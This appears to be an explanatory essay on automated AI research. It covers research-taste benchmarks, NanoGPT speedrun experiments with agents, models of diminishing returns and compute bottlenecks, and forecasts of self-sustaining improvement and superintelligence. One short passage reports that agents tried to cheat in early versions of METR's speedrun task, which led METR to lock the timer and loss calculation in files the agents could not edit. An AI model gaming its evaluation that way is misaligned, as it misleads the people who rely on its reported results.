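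The choice of score also matters. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that small models' benchmark accuracy is often noisy or no better than chance, and that their loss on general text predicts later performance poorly. A small model may get 25% on a four-option test whichever data it was trained on, even though better data has made it assign somewhat higher probabilities to the correct answers. When Magnusson and colleagues used such probabilities instead of accuracy, they could predict several benchmarks more than 80% of the time with 0.01% of the compute.

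A single training setting can also change the ranking. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), based on more than 20,000 training runs, reports rank correlations below 0.75 between small and large models at standard learning rates. When the small models used very low learning rates, the correlations rose above 0.92.

These results are encouraging, but the models in DataDecide's comparison differ in size by less than a factor of seven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the most important innovations in language modelling bring much smaller gains at small scale. The paper measures an innovation by its *compute-equivalent gain*, f(C). If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute C, the new one needs C/f(C) to match it.

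An earlier estimate had put the total gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and found that most contributed less than a factor of two and all of them together less than a factor of ten. They also compared Transformers of various sizes with LSTMs, an older type of network. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

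They extrapolated these trends to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 and obtained a total gain of 3,360 times. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for a factor of 1,309. Because gains multiply, we can compare them by their logarithms, which puts this share at 88% of the total (ln 1,309 ÷ ln 3,360). The exact factors are uncertain, since the largest model tested had 29 million parameters and the team may have missed better settings for the LSTMs. But the growing gap appeared in the experiments themselves, before any extrapolation.

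An innovation whose benefit grows with scale is hard to find by testing small models. Suppose one idea saves 10% of compute at every scale. Another wastes 10% in a small test, but its compute-equivalent gain grows by half with every tenfold increase in compute. Researchers who ran only the small test would choose the first idea, but at a million times the compute, the second would have a gain of 0.9 × 1.5⁶ ≈ 10. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a shortage of compute could therefore prevent researchers from discovering such ideas as well as from using them.

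*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reason why past progress favoured large models: researchers' compute was growing, so they developed methods suited to large scale. If so, a search with fixed compute might find more small-scale improvements than the historical record suggests. A laboratory would still have to check whether those improvements help its largest models.

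### Muon, an idea that transferred

Small-scale results do sometimes carry over to larger models. Muon is an optimizer that adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that it is about equally large in every direction. It first appeared in the third record of the NanoGPT speedrun, on a 124-million-parameter model. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese language models.

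It is less clear how much of Muon's advantage remains in larger models. Wen and colleagues found that Muon and similar optimizers trained a 100-million-parameter model 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice, but a 1.2-billion-parameter model only 1.1 times as fast. But *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters when the learning rate and another setting changed correctly with model size. With a less suitable rule for changing these settings, Muon was less than 1.1 times as fast at the largest size.

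An idea can fail at a larger scale because nobody has adjusted its settings. Testing candidates fairly means tuning each one again, which takes more compute. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) describes an efficient way to do this, in which researchers try many settings on a narrow model and fewer each time they double its width. Even then, the final run might receive little more than 20% of the total compute, with tuning taking the rest.

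Pre-training loss is also only a proxy for how useful a model will be. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared models of 30 million to 600 million parameters that were pre-trained with Muon or AdamW, then trained further on narrower data such as mathematics questions. With each optimizer tuned to minimize pre-training loss, Muon consistently reached a lower loss. But with enough pre-training text, the AdamW models had a better tradeoff between learning the new material and retaining the old.

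On one set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter for the 30-million-parameter model, but at only 10 for the 600-million-parameter model. An experiment using 20 tokens per parameter, a common choice, would therefore favour Muon on the smallest model and AdamW on the largest. Models like Kimi K2 are far larger than those Li and colleagues tested, so it is uncertain whether the same reversal affects them. METR suggests that Muon may complement scale, but in these comparisons its advantage over AdamW stayed the same or shrank as models grew.

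### Research taste as selection before the experiment

A researcher who can tell in advance that an experiment will fail or teach nothing saves all the resources it would have used. This ability to select before testing is part of research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn divide research taste into choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from results. Their benchmark, TasteVal, published in October 2026, gives everyone the same problems and measures the other two skills.

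TasteVal has eight secret AI research tasks. In a published example that is not one of the eight, the goal is to select the best 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion in nine languages. The model under test acts as the researcher and describes each experiment in words. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results for every model, so a model can't score well just by being a better programmer. Each attempt has 40 hours on one H100 and can run only one experiment at a time.

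Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six attempts per task. They also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent and had the same budgets. They compared each model's average over its attempts with the best human attempt on each task, which is a demanding standard because it is the best of about three.

The main measure is the *compute multiplier*:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needed to reach a score ÷ compute the model needed to reach it

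The comparison uses the final score of the expert or the model, whichever did worse. If the expert finishes with a score that the model reached after 20 of its 40 hours, the multiplier is 2. If the model finishes with a score that the expert reached after four hours, the multiplier is 0.1. When a model is far from the expert level, Jaffe and Sherburn first compare it with another model nearer its own level and then convert the result.

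GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest, at 2.30, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between them. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but its result hardly changed when that task was excluded for all models.

### Faster progress in speed than in final scores

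Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months, compared with every 14.0 months before. Their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Over nine months, these trends would make the multiplier eight times as large and the final scores about 1.5 times as large. The multiplier's faster growth would shorten some forecasts of AI progress if it also held for research on the largest models.

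Diminishing returns within each attempt can explain much of this difference. Suppose an expert finishes with a score of 1, and each doubling of compute adds 0.1 at that stage. A model that is eight times as efficient gets the equivalent of three extra doublings, so it finishes at 1.3. Its multiplier is 8, but its result is only 30% better. A laboratory benefits from the whole multiplier if it wants to reach a known level of performance sooner, but the final score is more informative if it wants a much better result than anyone has achieved.

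The tasks also suit automated research unusually well. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback. Scoring is precise and usually takes less than ten minutes. On four tasks, they also hid the scoring method and the validation scores. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison had still seen their scores. Both models made their own test sets in nearly every attempt, but results on Opus 4.5's test sets often predicted the real score poorly.

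In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also put several training runs into one experiment and seldom cancelled one because the idea looked bad, and both habits waste compute in a search limited to 40 GPU-hours.

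Models can replace some experiments with more thought. In one version of the test, Opus 5.0 had to write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current one finished first. It began to predict results and set conditions for stopping an experiment. Its compute efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the interval for that gain includes zero, and its total cost rose by 53%. The extra thinking could still be worthwhile when GPUs are scarce or each experiment takes a long time.

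Jaffe and Sherburn used a language model to classify 540 official submissions, none of which contained a component new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, and 72% of them combined existing methods. TasteVal therefore shows that recent models can choose well among experiments based on known ideas, at least on problems with quick feedback. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, and most of the difference was the expert's salary.

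### Choosing the next step in real research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a test that compared Claude models' research decisions with those of the company's own researchers. In records of open-ended investigations, Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the researcher or the model had chosen better. It judged the model's choice better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% of the time for the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

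The researcher's choice at these moments was known to be poor. Anthropic also tested 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview had the same 20% rate, its suggestions would be better more than half the time overall only if at least 68% of all decisions were detours. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge compared the known result of the researcher's choice with a guess about the model's.

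The improvement from 51% to 64% is still useful evidence, because both models were tested on the same moments. It suggests that a newer model could help a researcher who already suspects an investigation has gone wrong. Letting the model choose every step would require a way to recognise when the researcher is right.

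## Why returns to automated search diminish

A search can stop finding improvements before its budget runs out. In Si, Yang and colleagues' search, results from two of the three models levelled off early, although much better recipes existed. Cunningham and Shetty explain this pattern with a deliberately simple model in which possible improvements are apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly and cheaply but only up to a certain height, while a human picks more slowly but can reach the whole tree.

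### The apple-picking model

Let x_A be the money spent on the agent and x_H the money spent on human researchers. The share of all possible improvements that nobody has found yet is

remaining = λ · exp(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · exp(−r_H·x_H).

Here λ is the agent's *reach*, the share of improvements it can find. The rates r_A and r_H measure how quickly the agent and the humans find undiscovered improvements per unit of spending. The first term covers improvements within the agent's reach, which both can find, and the second covers deeper ones, which only humans can find. "Deep" means only "beyond this agent's reach", so the agent may still be able to find an idea that looks sophisticated to a person.

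Suppose λ = 0.6, r_A = 5 and r_H = 1. The agent is then five times as cost-effective as a human on the improvements it can reach, but it can never find the other 40%. A sensible laboratory starts with the agent and switches to humans when an extra unit of money finds as much either way, which happens at

x_A = (1/r_A) · ln[λ(r_A − r_H) ÷ ((1 − λ)·r_H)] = 0.2 × ln 6 ≈ 0.36.

By then the agent has found half of all the improvements, and it can find only 10 of the remaining 50 percentage points. Per unit of money, the agent finds improvements at a rate of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and humans at 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. From then on, all the money should go to humans.

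| Total budget | Found by agent alone | Found by humans alone | Found with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 24% | 10% | 24% |
| 0.36 | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 59% | 71% |
| 1.80 | 60% | 83% | 88% |

The agent and the humans make equal progress at a budget of about 0.90. Doubling the budget from there adds less than one percentage point to the agent's total but 24 to the humans'.

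In this model, a cheaper agent saves money but hardly gets any further. If the agent in the example became ten times as cost-effective, the point of equal progress would move only from 0.90 to 0.92. Raising its reach from 0.6 to 0.8 would move that point to 1.61.

An agent's returns also depend on whether humans or another agent searched before it. Humans find the same fraction of shallow improvements as of deep ones, so however much they have done already, a new agent can still find 60% of what is left. An earlier agent removes only the shallow ones. Once the agent in the example has used its 0.36 units, it can reach only a fifth of the remaining improvements, and a second run of the same agent is no more productive per unit than a human, even at the start of that run. Two copies of an agent therefore won't do as much as two researchers, even if one copy does as much as one researcher.

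Most models of AI-assisted research assume that AI produces a lasting increase in the pace of research. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents instead produces a single jump, after which progress returns to the human rate until a better agent arrives. Cunningham and Shetty see a similar pattern in the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They quote Terence Tao, who said that AI had helped to solve about 50 of them, that some 600 remained, and that a few more might be solved at the next big advance in the models.

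### What the NanoGPT speedrun shows

The speedrun has an unusually complete record of how improvements accumulate. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR used an AI coding assistant to classify every record by how obvious its idea was. Shallow records included upgrading to a newer version of the PyTorch library and changing one constant from 30 to 15. Moderate ones adapted a known technique, which took some expertise. Deep ones introduced a new idea or borrowed one from a distant field. The Muon optimizer was classed as a breakthrough.

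Shallow and moderate records together account for a speedup of about 21 times, out of a total of 31 times. Because speedups multiply, the deeper ideas contributed the remaining factor of about 31 ÷ 21 ≈ 1.5. Most of the progress therefore came from the kinds of ideas an agent might plausibly find.

Some of these ideas were easy only because other people had already done the hard part. Record 12 made training 30% faster by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released tool for programming a model's attention mechanism that was sophisticated but simple to switch to. Of the first 20 records, only Muon originated in the speedrun, and the rest imported or adapted outside work. A third of the later records were original inventions, which suggests that fewer ready-made ideas were left.

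Four records up to March 2026 credit an AI agent alongside a person. All came from specialised research systems, and METR rated each as shallow or moderate. One replaced slow Python loops with library calls, for a gain of about 1.2%. Another system, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

These records are weak evidence that agents find only shallow ideas, because most recent human records are shallow or moderate as well. Even if one in five human records were deep, a random sample of four would contain no deep ones 41% of the time. The list of records also omits failed attempts and the compute used for each success, and the agents' human partners may have done much of the steering.

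The contest had 82 records by April 2026, and the best time was 79.7 seconds by June. Recursive, an AI company, then claimed to have beaten that time with an automated system. BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results* gives the new time as 77.5 seconds, while a researcher's post listed on Backlist gives 77.34. Either would be an improvement of just under 3%. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counted five AI-attributed contributions by mid-August and judged their share of the total progress to be fairly small.

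The same survey found no clear acceleration around January 2026 in any of the seven long-running optimisation efforts it examined, which included the speedrun, the chess program Stockfish and two measures of progress on scheduling-type problems. Reports of software vulnerabilities, by contrast, rose sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026.

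The apple-picking model could explain the contrast if old software still contains many shallow bugs while popular contests have few shallow improvements left. METR lists other explanations, such as heavier spending on finding vulnerabilities and laboratories keeping their algorithmic discoveries secret. The survey does not distinguish between these explanations, or rule out that unreported AI use contributed to the speedrun's steady progress since September 2025.

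### Finding the budget at which humans overtake

In a more direct test, *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave people and agents the same problems and the same budget. It compared 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts with attempts by agents built on the 2024 models o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, across seven machine learning tasks such as speeding up a GPU kernel.

With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 they scored twice as high as the best agent. The apple-picking model predicts this reversal, but the longer budgets combine separate attempts. The human score at 32 hours is the best of several experts' scores, so it reflects differences between people as well as the benefit of working longer. Wijk and colleagues also gave agents and experts equal time rather than equal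 money, and an hour of an agent's work cost far less than an hour of an expert's.

In July 2026, METR proposed comparing people and agents by total cost, including experiments. Its measure is the *expenditure horizon*. If s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the scores that an agent and a human reach with budget x, the formal definition by METR (2026) is

expenditure horizon = the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x).

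In the worked example, the horizon is 0.90. An agent that beats humans at every budget has no finite horizon. If the two curves rise at nearly the same rate, a small error in either can greatly shift the point where they cross.

To apply the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two leading contributors estimated that they had spent a total of about 140 hours on six records, which gave a combined speedup of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. A language model then estimated the hours behind all the records from their code and discussions, and METR scaled these estimates up to match the contributors' own. This gave about 16 hours per 1% speedup, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500.

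The records may have taken considerably more work than this. One contributor said he had also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas in general. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. METR did not count this time or the research in papers that some records drew on.

METR then started six agents, each running on a different model, from record 78, which was set in March 2026 with a time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could use 32 H100 GPUs and spend up to $10,000 over five days. After agents tried to cheat in early versions of the task, METR moved the timer and loss calculation into files that the agents could not edit.

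The agents' best scores rose in every run, but much of the rise was luck. METR re-ran each apparently improved solution at least 40 times. The gains of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. METR's summary gives the range for all six as $0 to $3,000. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest confirmed speedup, about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%.

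| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The horizons depend heavily on the price of human work. Dividing each horizon by that price gives the speedup at which the curves cross. For Opus 4.8, moving from the middle price to the highest raises the horizon more than fourfold in dollars, but the speedup only rises from 1.3% to 1.4%. The speedup is therefore the more robust result. It is small compared with the 57% that people had cut from the training time since record 19.

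At $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimated that March 2026 agents could do the equivalent of one week to one month of professional work on a well-studied problem. The speedrun runs fall short of that range, even though they used later models.

Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs. The human contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records, often testing on a single GPU, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The agents had continuous access to 32 GPUs and probably used them wastefully. METR expects a better harness to lower the cost but not to raise the final speedup. In the model, this would increase r_A and leave λ unchanged.

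The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes made by the two best agents and judged that those responsible for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's were worth adding to the contest's code. He liked a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 had found by measuring where each training step spent its time. He rejected tricks that worked only for the contest's exact loss target, such as freezing part of the network just before the model reached it. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", and most of GPT-5.5's roughly 650 variants were permutations of a few settings.

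These findings cover only agents working alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* says perhaps the study's biggest limitation is that it leaves out people working with AI, and METR acknowledges this omission. A researcher who knows when to use an agent should do better than either would alone, but METR cites an earlier experiment in which people did worse with AI assistance than without it.

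### How well the model's assumptions hold

The two curves can cross even if agents have no fixed limit on what they can find. With such a limit, an agent's progress should nearly stop once it has found what it can. METR instead reports that the newer models it tested gained roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, into the thousands of dollars. On a graph with linear axes, such a curve looks like a plateau even though it has no ceiling, and a human curve that rises in a straight line will eventually cross it. Best-of-N sampling also gives smaller gains with each added candidate, even when nothing limits which ideas the proposer can have.

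This fits the model if some reachable improvements are much harder for the agent to find than others. Reach is then less like a fixed limit than a gradual increase in the effort needed to find further improvements, and the practical question is how quickly that effort increases.

Longer runs show the same pattern. Prime Intellect runs agents on another track of the speedrun, where contestants try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible and may change only the optimizer and related settings. The company's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs with 18 models, each run using eight H200 GPUs and some lasting about eight days. In its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* results, Claude Fable 5 had cut the number of steps to 3,010 after a day and to 2,726 after 8.7 days.

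The percentages published with those results imply a starting point of about 3,290 steps. Fable 5 therefore cut 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the following week. Its daily gains fell steeply, but progress was far from stopping. Claude Sonnet 5 improved only from 3,120 steps to 3,105 on its second day. These are the best results for each model and the runs differ in length, so the comparison is rough.

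Reach also depends on more than the model. Kimi K3 got down to 2,930 steps in one harness and 2,974 in another, though chance may explain a gap of that size. A model can also appear to have a longer reach because it already knows about later records. When METR started agents from a 2024 speedrun record, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and named one from a later record. METR did not count those runs as evidence. It tested the models in its main study for knowledge of records after number 78 and found none.

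There is better evidence that new models can do tasks earlier ones couldn't, and don't just do the same work more efficiently. METR's review of capability measures cites research by McFadyen and colleagues, who found that the gains between model generations came mainly from more tasks becoming possible and from greater reliability, and less from efficiency.

The model also assumes that discoveries are independent, meaning that finding one improvement doesn't make others easier, harder or less valuable. Prime Intellect's earlier experiment, *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), gives reasons to doubt this. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 training runs on the optimizer track over two weeks. Both kept adding components to their training recipes and rarely tried removing any. When the team had Claude remove components one at a time and retune some settings, the best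 result improved by about 20 steps, because some of the additions were harmful.

Whether a component helps can also depend on settings that the agent hasn't adjusted. The agents often tested a new optimizer without first retuning basic settings such as the learning rate, then dropped it when it did badly. Prime Intellect gives Shampoo and SOAP as examples from the first round. In the last round, both agents' best recipes used SOAP for part of the network. An agent can therefore miss an improvement that it could have found with better testing.

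The weakest assumption is that human discoveries create no new openings for agents. Cunningham and Shetty say that they leave such openings out, but agents on the optimizer track depended on them. In one round, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check so that the agents could not just recombine public methods. The agents produced many ideas but could not make any of them work. They made progress again when they could use new human submissions, especially a variant of Muon called Contra-Muon. Claude finished at 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 at 2,950, compared with a human record of 2,990.

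Neither agent regularly checked for new human work, and Claude found Contra-Muon only because the team had restarted it. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to see what the agents were doing. The experiment also had no comparison in which agents continued for equally long without the new ideas. Still, the failure of the novelty round and the content of the winning recipes suggest that the later gains came from human ideas.

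If new ideas regularly lead to shallow follow-ups, the model's forecast of one-time jumps is too pessimistic. Suppose every 1% improvement that people find opens up follow-ups worth another 0.2%. Cheap agents could then raise the rate of progress by up to a fifth for as long as people kept supplying new ideas, even after the agents had exhausted the original shallow improvements.

People can also make fast progress after a long pause. The main speedrun advanced little between January and August 2025, then sped up. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes behind that drop, none of which saved more than about four seconds by the author's rough estimates. Modest improvements were evidently still available during the months without records.

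The model uses a single human rate, r_H, for both shallow and deep ideas, so a given amount of human work always removes the same proportion of what remains. METR's estimates fit this assumption surprisingly well. A 1% speedup took about as much work when the training time was three minutes as when it was one and a half. The two contributors agreed, saying that their skills and tools had improved while the remaining ideas got harder to find, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

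METR's language model estimated that original inventions took about eight times as much work per 1% as imported techniques, which would contradict a single rate. But METR had told the model how it classified each idea and that inventions probably needed more exploration, so the estimate partly reflects those instructions.

### When improvement would sustain itself

The tree changes if the apples are improvements to AI itself, because each harvest can extend the reach of the next agent. Cunningham and Shetty assume that agents find everything within their reach before the next generation arrives, and that

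next generation's reach = β × (total improvements found − ā),

with a reach of zero if the total is below ā. The constant ā is the number of improvements needed before anyone can build a useful agent at all. The constant β is how much each further improvement adds to reach.

Suppose reach increases by a small amount δ, and let f(λ) be the density of improvements at the edge of the agent's reach. The taller agent finds about f(λ)·δ more improvements, which extend the next generation's reach by β·f(λ)·δ. Each increase is larger than the one before if

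f(λ)·β > 1.

If the product stays at 1.2, an increase of 0.010 leads to increases of 0.012, 0.0144 and so on. If it stays at 0.8, the increases shrink and never total more than 0.05. Self-sustaining improvement therefore requires many undiscovered improvements just beyond the current agent's reach, each with a large enough effect on the next agent. Measured by METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, each doubling has to cause more than one doubling in the next generation.

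If people have already found a share h of the improvements just above the agent's reach, an agent with a longer reach gains only the rest, and the condition becomes β·(1 − h)·f(λ) > 1. Human progress still extends the agent's reach directly, but it leaves less for the agent to contribute.

Cunningham and Shetty call this version "just a proof of concept", and much of the difficulty is in β. A recipe that trains the same model 1.5% faster saves compute, but the speedrun doesn't measure how much more the next agent could discover as a result. Their model also doesn't account for scarce experimental compute, which economic models of AI research treat as a separate input.

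The inequality is algebraic, so evidence can refute only the claim that it holds at a given time. A laboratory could let each generation of agents improve the training of the next without new human ideas, then measure each generation's reach on fresh problems. If the gains in reach shrank over successive generations, that would count against self-sustaining improvement at that stage, while growing gains would support it. Faster AI progress overall would not settle the question, because people and larger computing budgets contribute to every new model.

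Restarting a stalled search many times from the same point would be cheaper and could refute the apple-picking model. Some restarts would use the same AI model, others a newer one, and others the same one plus one recent human idea. If the apple-picking model is right, the same AI model will gain almost nothing by itself, and a newer one will quickly find more improvements. If the same AI model gained as much from a second, equal budget as from the first, the assumption that its reach is fixed would be wrong. If a single human idea restarted progress, as seems to have happened on the optimizer track, the apple-picking model would need to allow for new ideas creating more easy improvements.

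## Forecasts of how far automated search can go

In the apple-picking model, money buys progress directly. A real laboratory pays for researchers and experiments separately, and it may soon be able to add AI researchers much faster than GPUs. The *compute-bottleneck argument* is that if every idea still needs a test, most ideas from a million AI researchers will be left waiting for GPUs.

### Labour and experimental compute

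Economists often describe the problem with a constant-elasticity production function. If K is experimental compute and L is research labour, whether human or AI, research output is

F(K, L) = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight a sets the relative importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, the formula reduces to

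F = 2KL ÷ (K + L).

A laboratory that starts with one unit of each input produces one unit of research. Unlimited labour can at most double that output if compute stays fixed. The table gives the output for other elasticities, again with equal weights and one unit of compute.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
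| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

Output has a ceiling when σ is below 1 and the inputs are *complements*, but not when σ is above 1 and they are *substitutes*. The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1, reaching 512 at σ = 0.9. Evidence that labour and compute are complements would therefore show that a bottleneck exists, but it might still be a long way off.

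Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this function into an equation for the quality of a laboratory's algorithms, A:

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ.

Here θ is a constant, φ describes how past progress affects the next discovery, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. Once AI systems can replace human researchers, better algorithms let the laboratory run more of these systems on the same chips, so L grows with A.

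If labour and compute are substitutes, A can grow explosively on fixed hardware when φ + λ > 1. If they are complements, F reaches its ceiling, so explosive growth requires φ > 1. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.7, for example, growth is explosive in the first case but not in the second. Whitfill and Wu find φ > 1 implausible because a fixed team of humans could then set off explosive growth without AI.

### Two estimates from the same records

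To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. If compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to wages, compute and staff are substitutes if firms respond by raising compute per employee by more than 10%, and complements if they raise it by less.

Their first version of the model counts raw computing power. Its price fell steeply relative to wages, firms bought much more of it per employee, and σ came out at 2.58. The second version counts experiments close to the scale of the largest models:

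E = x × research compute ÷ compute used to train frontier models.

The factor x is how much compute smaller experiments save. If a test with a thousandth of the frontier compute is informative enough, x is 1,000. Frontier models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and σ was estimated at −0.10. In theory, σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour can't replace experiments at all.

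The first version leaves a software-only explosion possible, while the second makes it very unlikely. The data can't show which is right, because there are only 27 observations, each for one firm in one year, and research compute is a guess. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every firm and year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* instead cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two estimates may use different definitions of research compute. An error in the ratio would not affect σ if the true ratio was constant, but could distort it badly if the ratio changed over the decade.

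The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute matters most in the second version. With that ratio fixed, the estimate depends on whether firms employed fewer people when wages rose relative to compute prices, after adjusting for the size of their training runs. The headcounts also include operations and product staff.

A laboratory could directly measure how research progress depends on labour and compute by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes this experiment, along with a much cheaper survey of managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

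Another reply works even if labour and compute are complements. Better algorithms can reduce the compute needed to run experiments as well as automated researchers. If a gain in A multiplies both effective inputs equally, F no longer hits a ceiling, and the condition for an explosion returns to φ + λ > 1. The reply fails if useful experiments have to keep pace with the frontier, because better algorithms then improve frontier models as much as experiments, and the laboratory can run no more near-frontier tests than before.

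### Better choices as extra compute

In these equations, every unit of labour is the same. The AI researchers become more numerous but never get better at deciding what to test. If research taste improves, the laboratory learns more from each experiment, and the production function becomes

F(T × K, L),

where T is the compute multiplier due to taste. With σ = 0.5 and unlimited labour, tripling T raises the ceiling from 2 to 6 without a single new GPU.

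The best-of-N model shows how large the effect can be. In the earlier example, a judge whose ratings had a correlation of only 0.4 with value picked ten of 1,000 ideas to test. The team would have to test more than 100 randomly chosen ideas to do as well, which is about ten times as many experiments.

Taste still can't replace the final tests, and the judge is this useful only if its judgments stay correlated with value as the ideas improve. Predictors of experimental results have done best on ideas similar to those already tried. The reply to the compute-bottleneck argument therefore depends on how good the selection signals available before an experiment become, especially for unfamiliar ideas.

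### How the AI Futures Model uses taste

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced the AI Futures Model, the best-known forecasting model built around research taste. The model first estimates when AI will automate coding, then when AI will match the taste of the best human researchers, and finally how quickly AI systems will improve once they do all the research. Automated coding makes experiments faster to implement, but this helps less as the laboratory runs short of compute, and taste then matters most.

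In outline, research effort is taste multiplied by the rate at which the laboratory can run experiments. If S is the efficiency of AI software, then

growth rate of S = research effort ÷ S^β,

where β measures how much harder further improvements become. Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by S. With compute and the rate of experiments fixed, taste grows as S^m, and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m − β).

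If m is greater than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. This is a *taste-only singularity*, an acceleration that needs no improvement in coding and no extra compute. With m = 1.2 and β = 1, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, until progress runs into physical limits. With m = 0.8 and the same β, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

The model's last milestone is artificial superintelligence, or ASI. An ASI outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. The forecasters convert research ability into general ability only very roughly, so the dates for ASI are less certain than the dates for research milestones.

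### What TasteVal changes

The model's value for m used to come from expert judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn instead based it on the trend from TasteVal, their benchmark of how well models choose and interpret experiments. They measured progress against the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 ECI points. The parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the model, implied a doubling about every 8 points.

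| Forecast with Kokotajlo's other parameters | His estimate of taste | TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Chance of ASI before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median date for ASI | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations and don't offer them as forecasts. The extrapolations assume that the recent trend will continue, that taste improves as fast in frontier research as on tasks that use one GPU and can be scored quickly, and that skills TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate.

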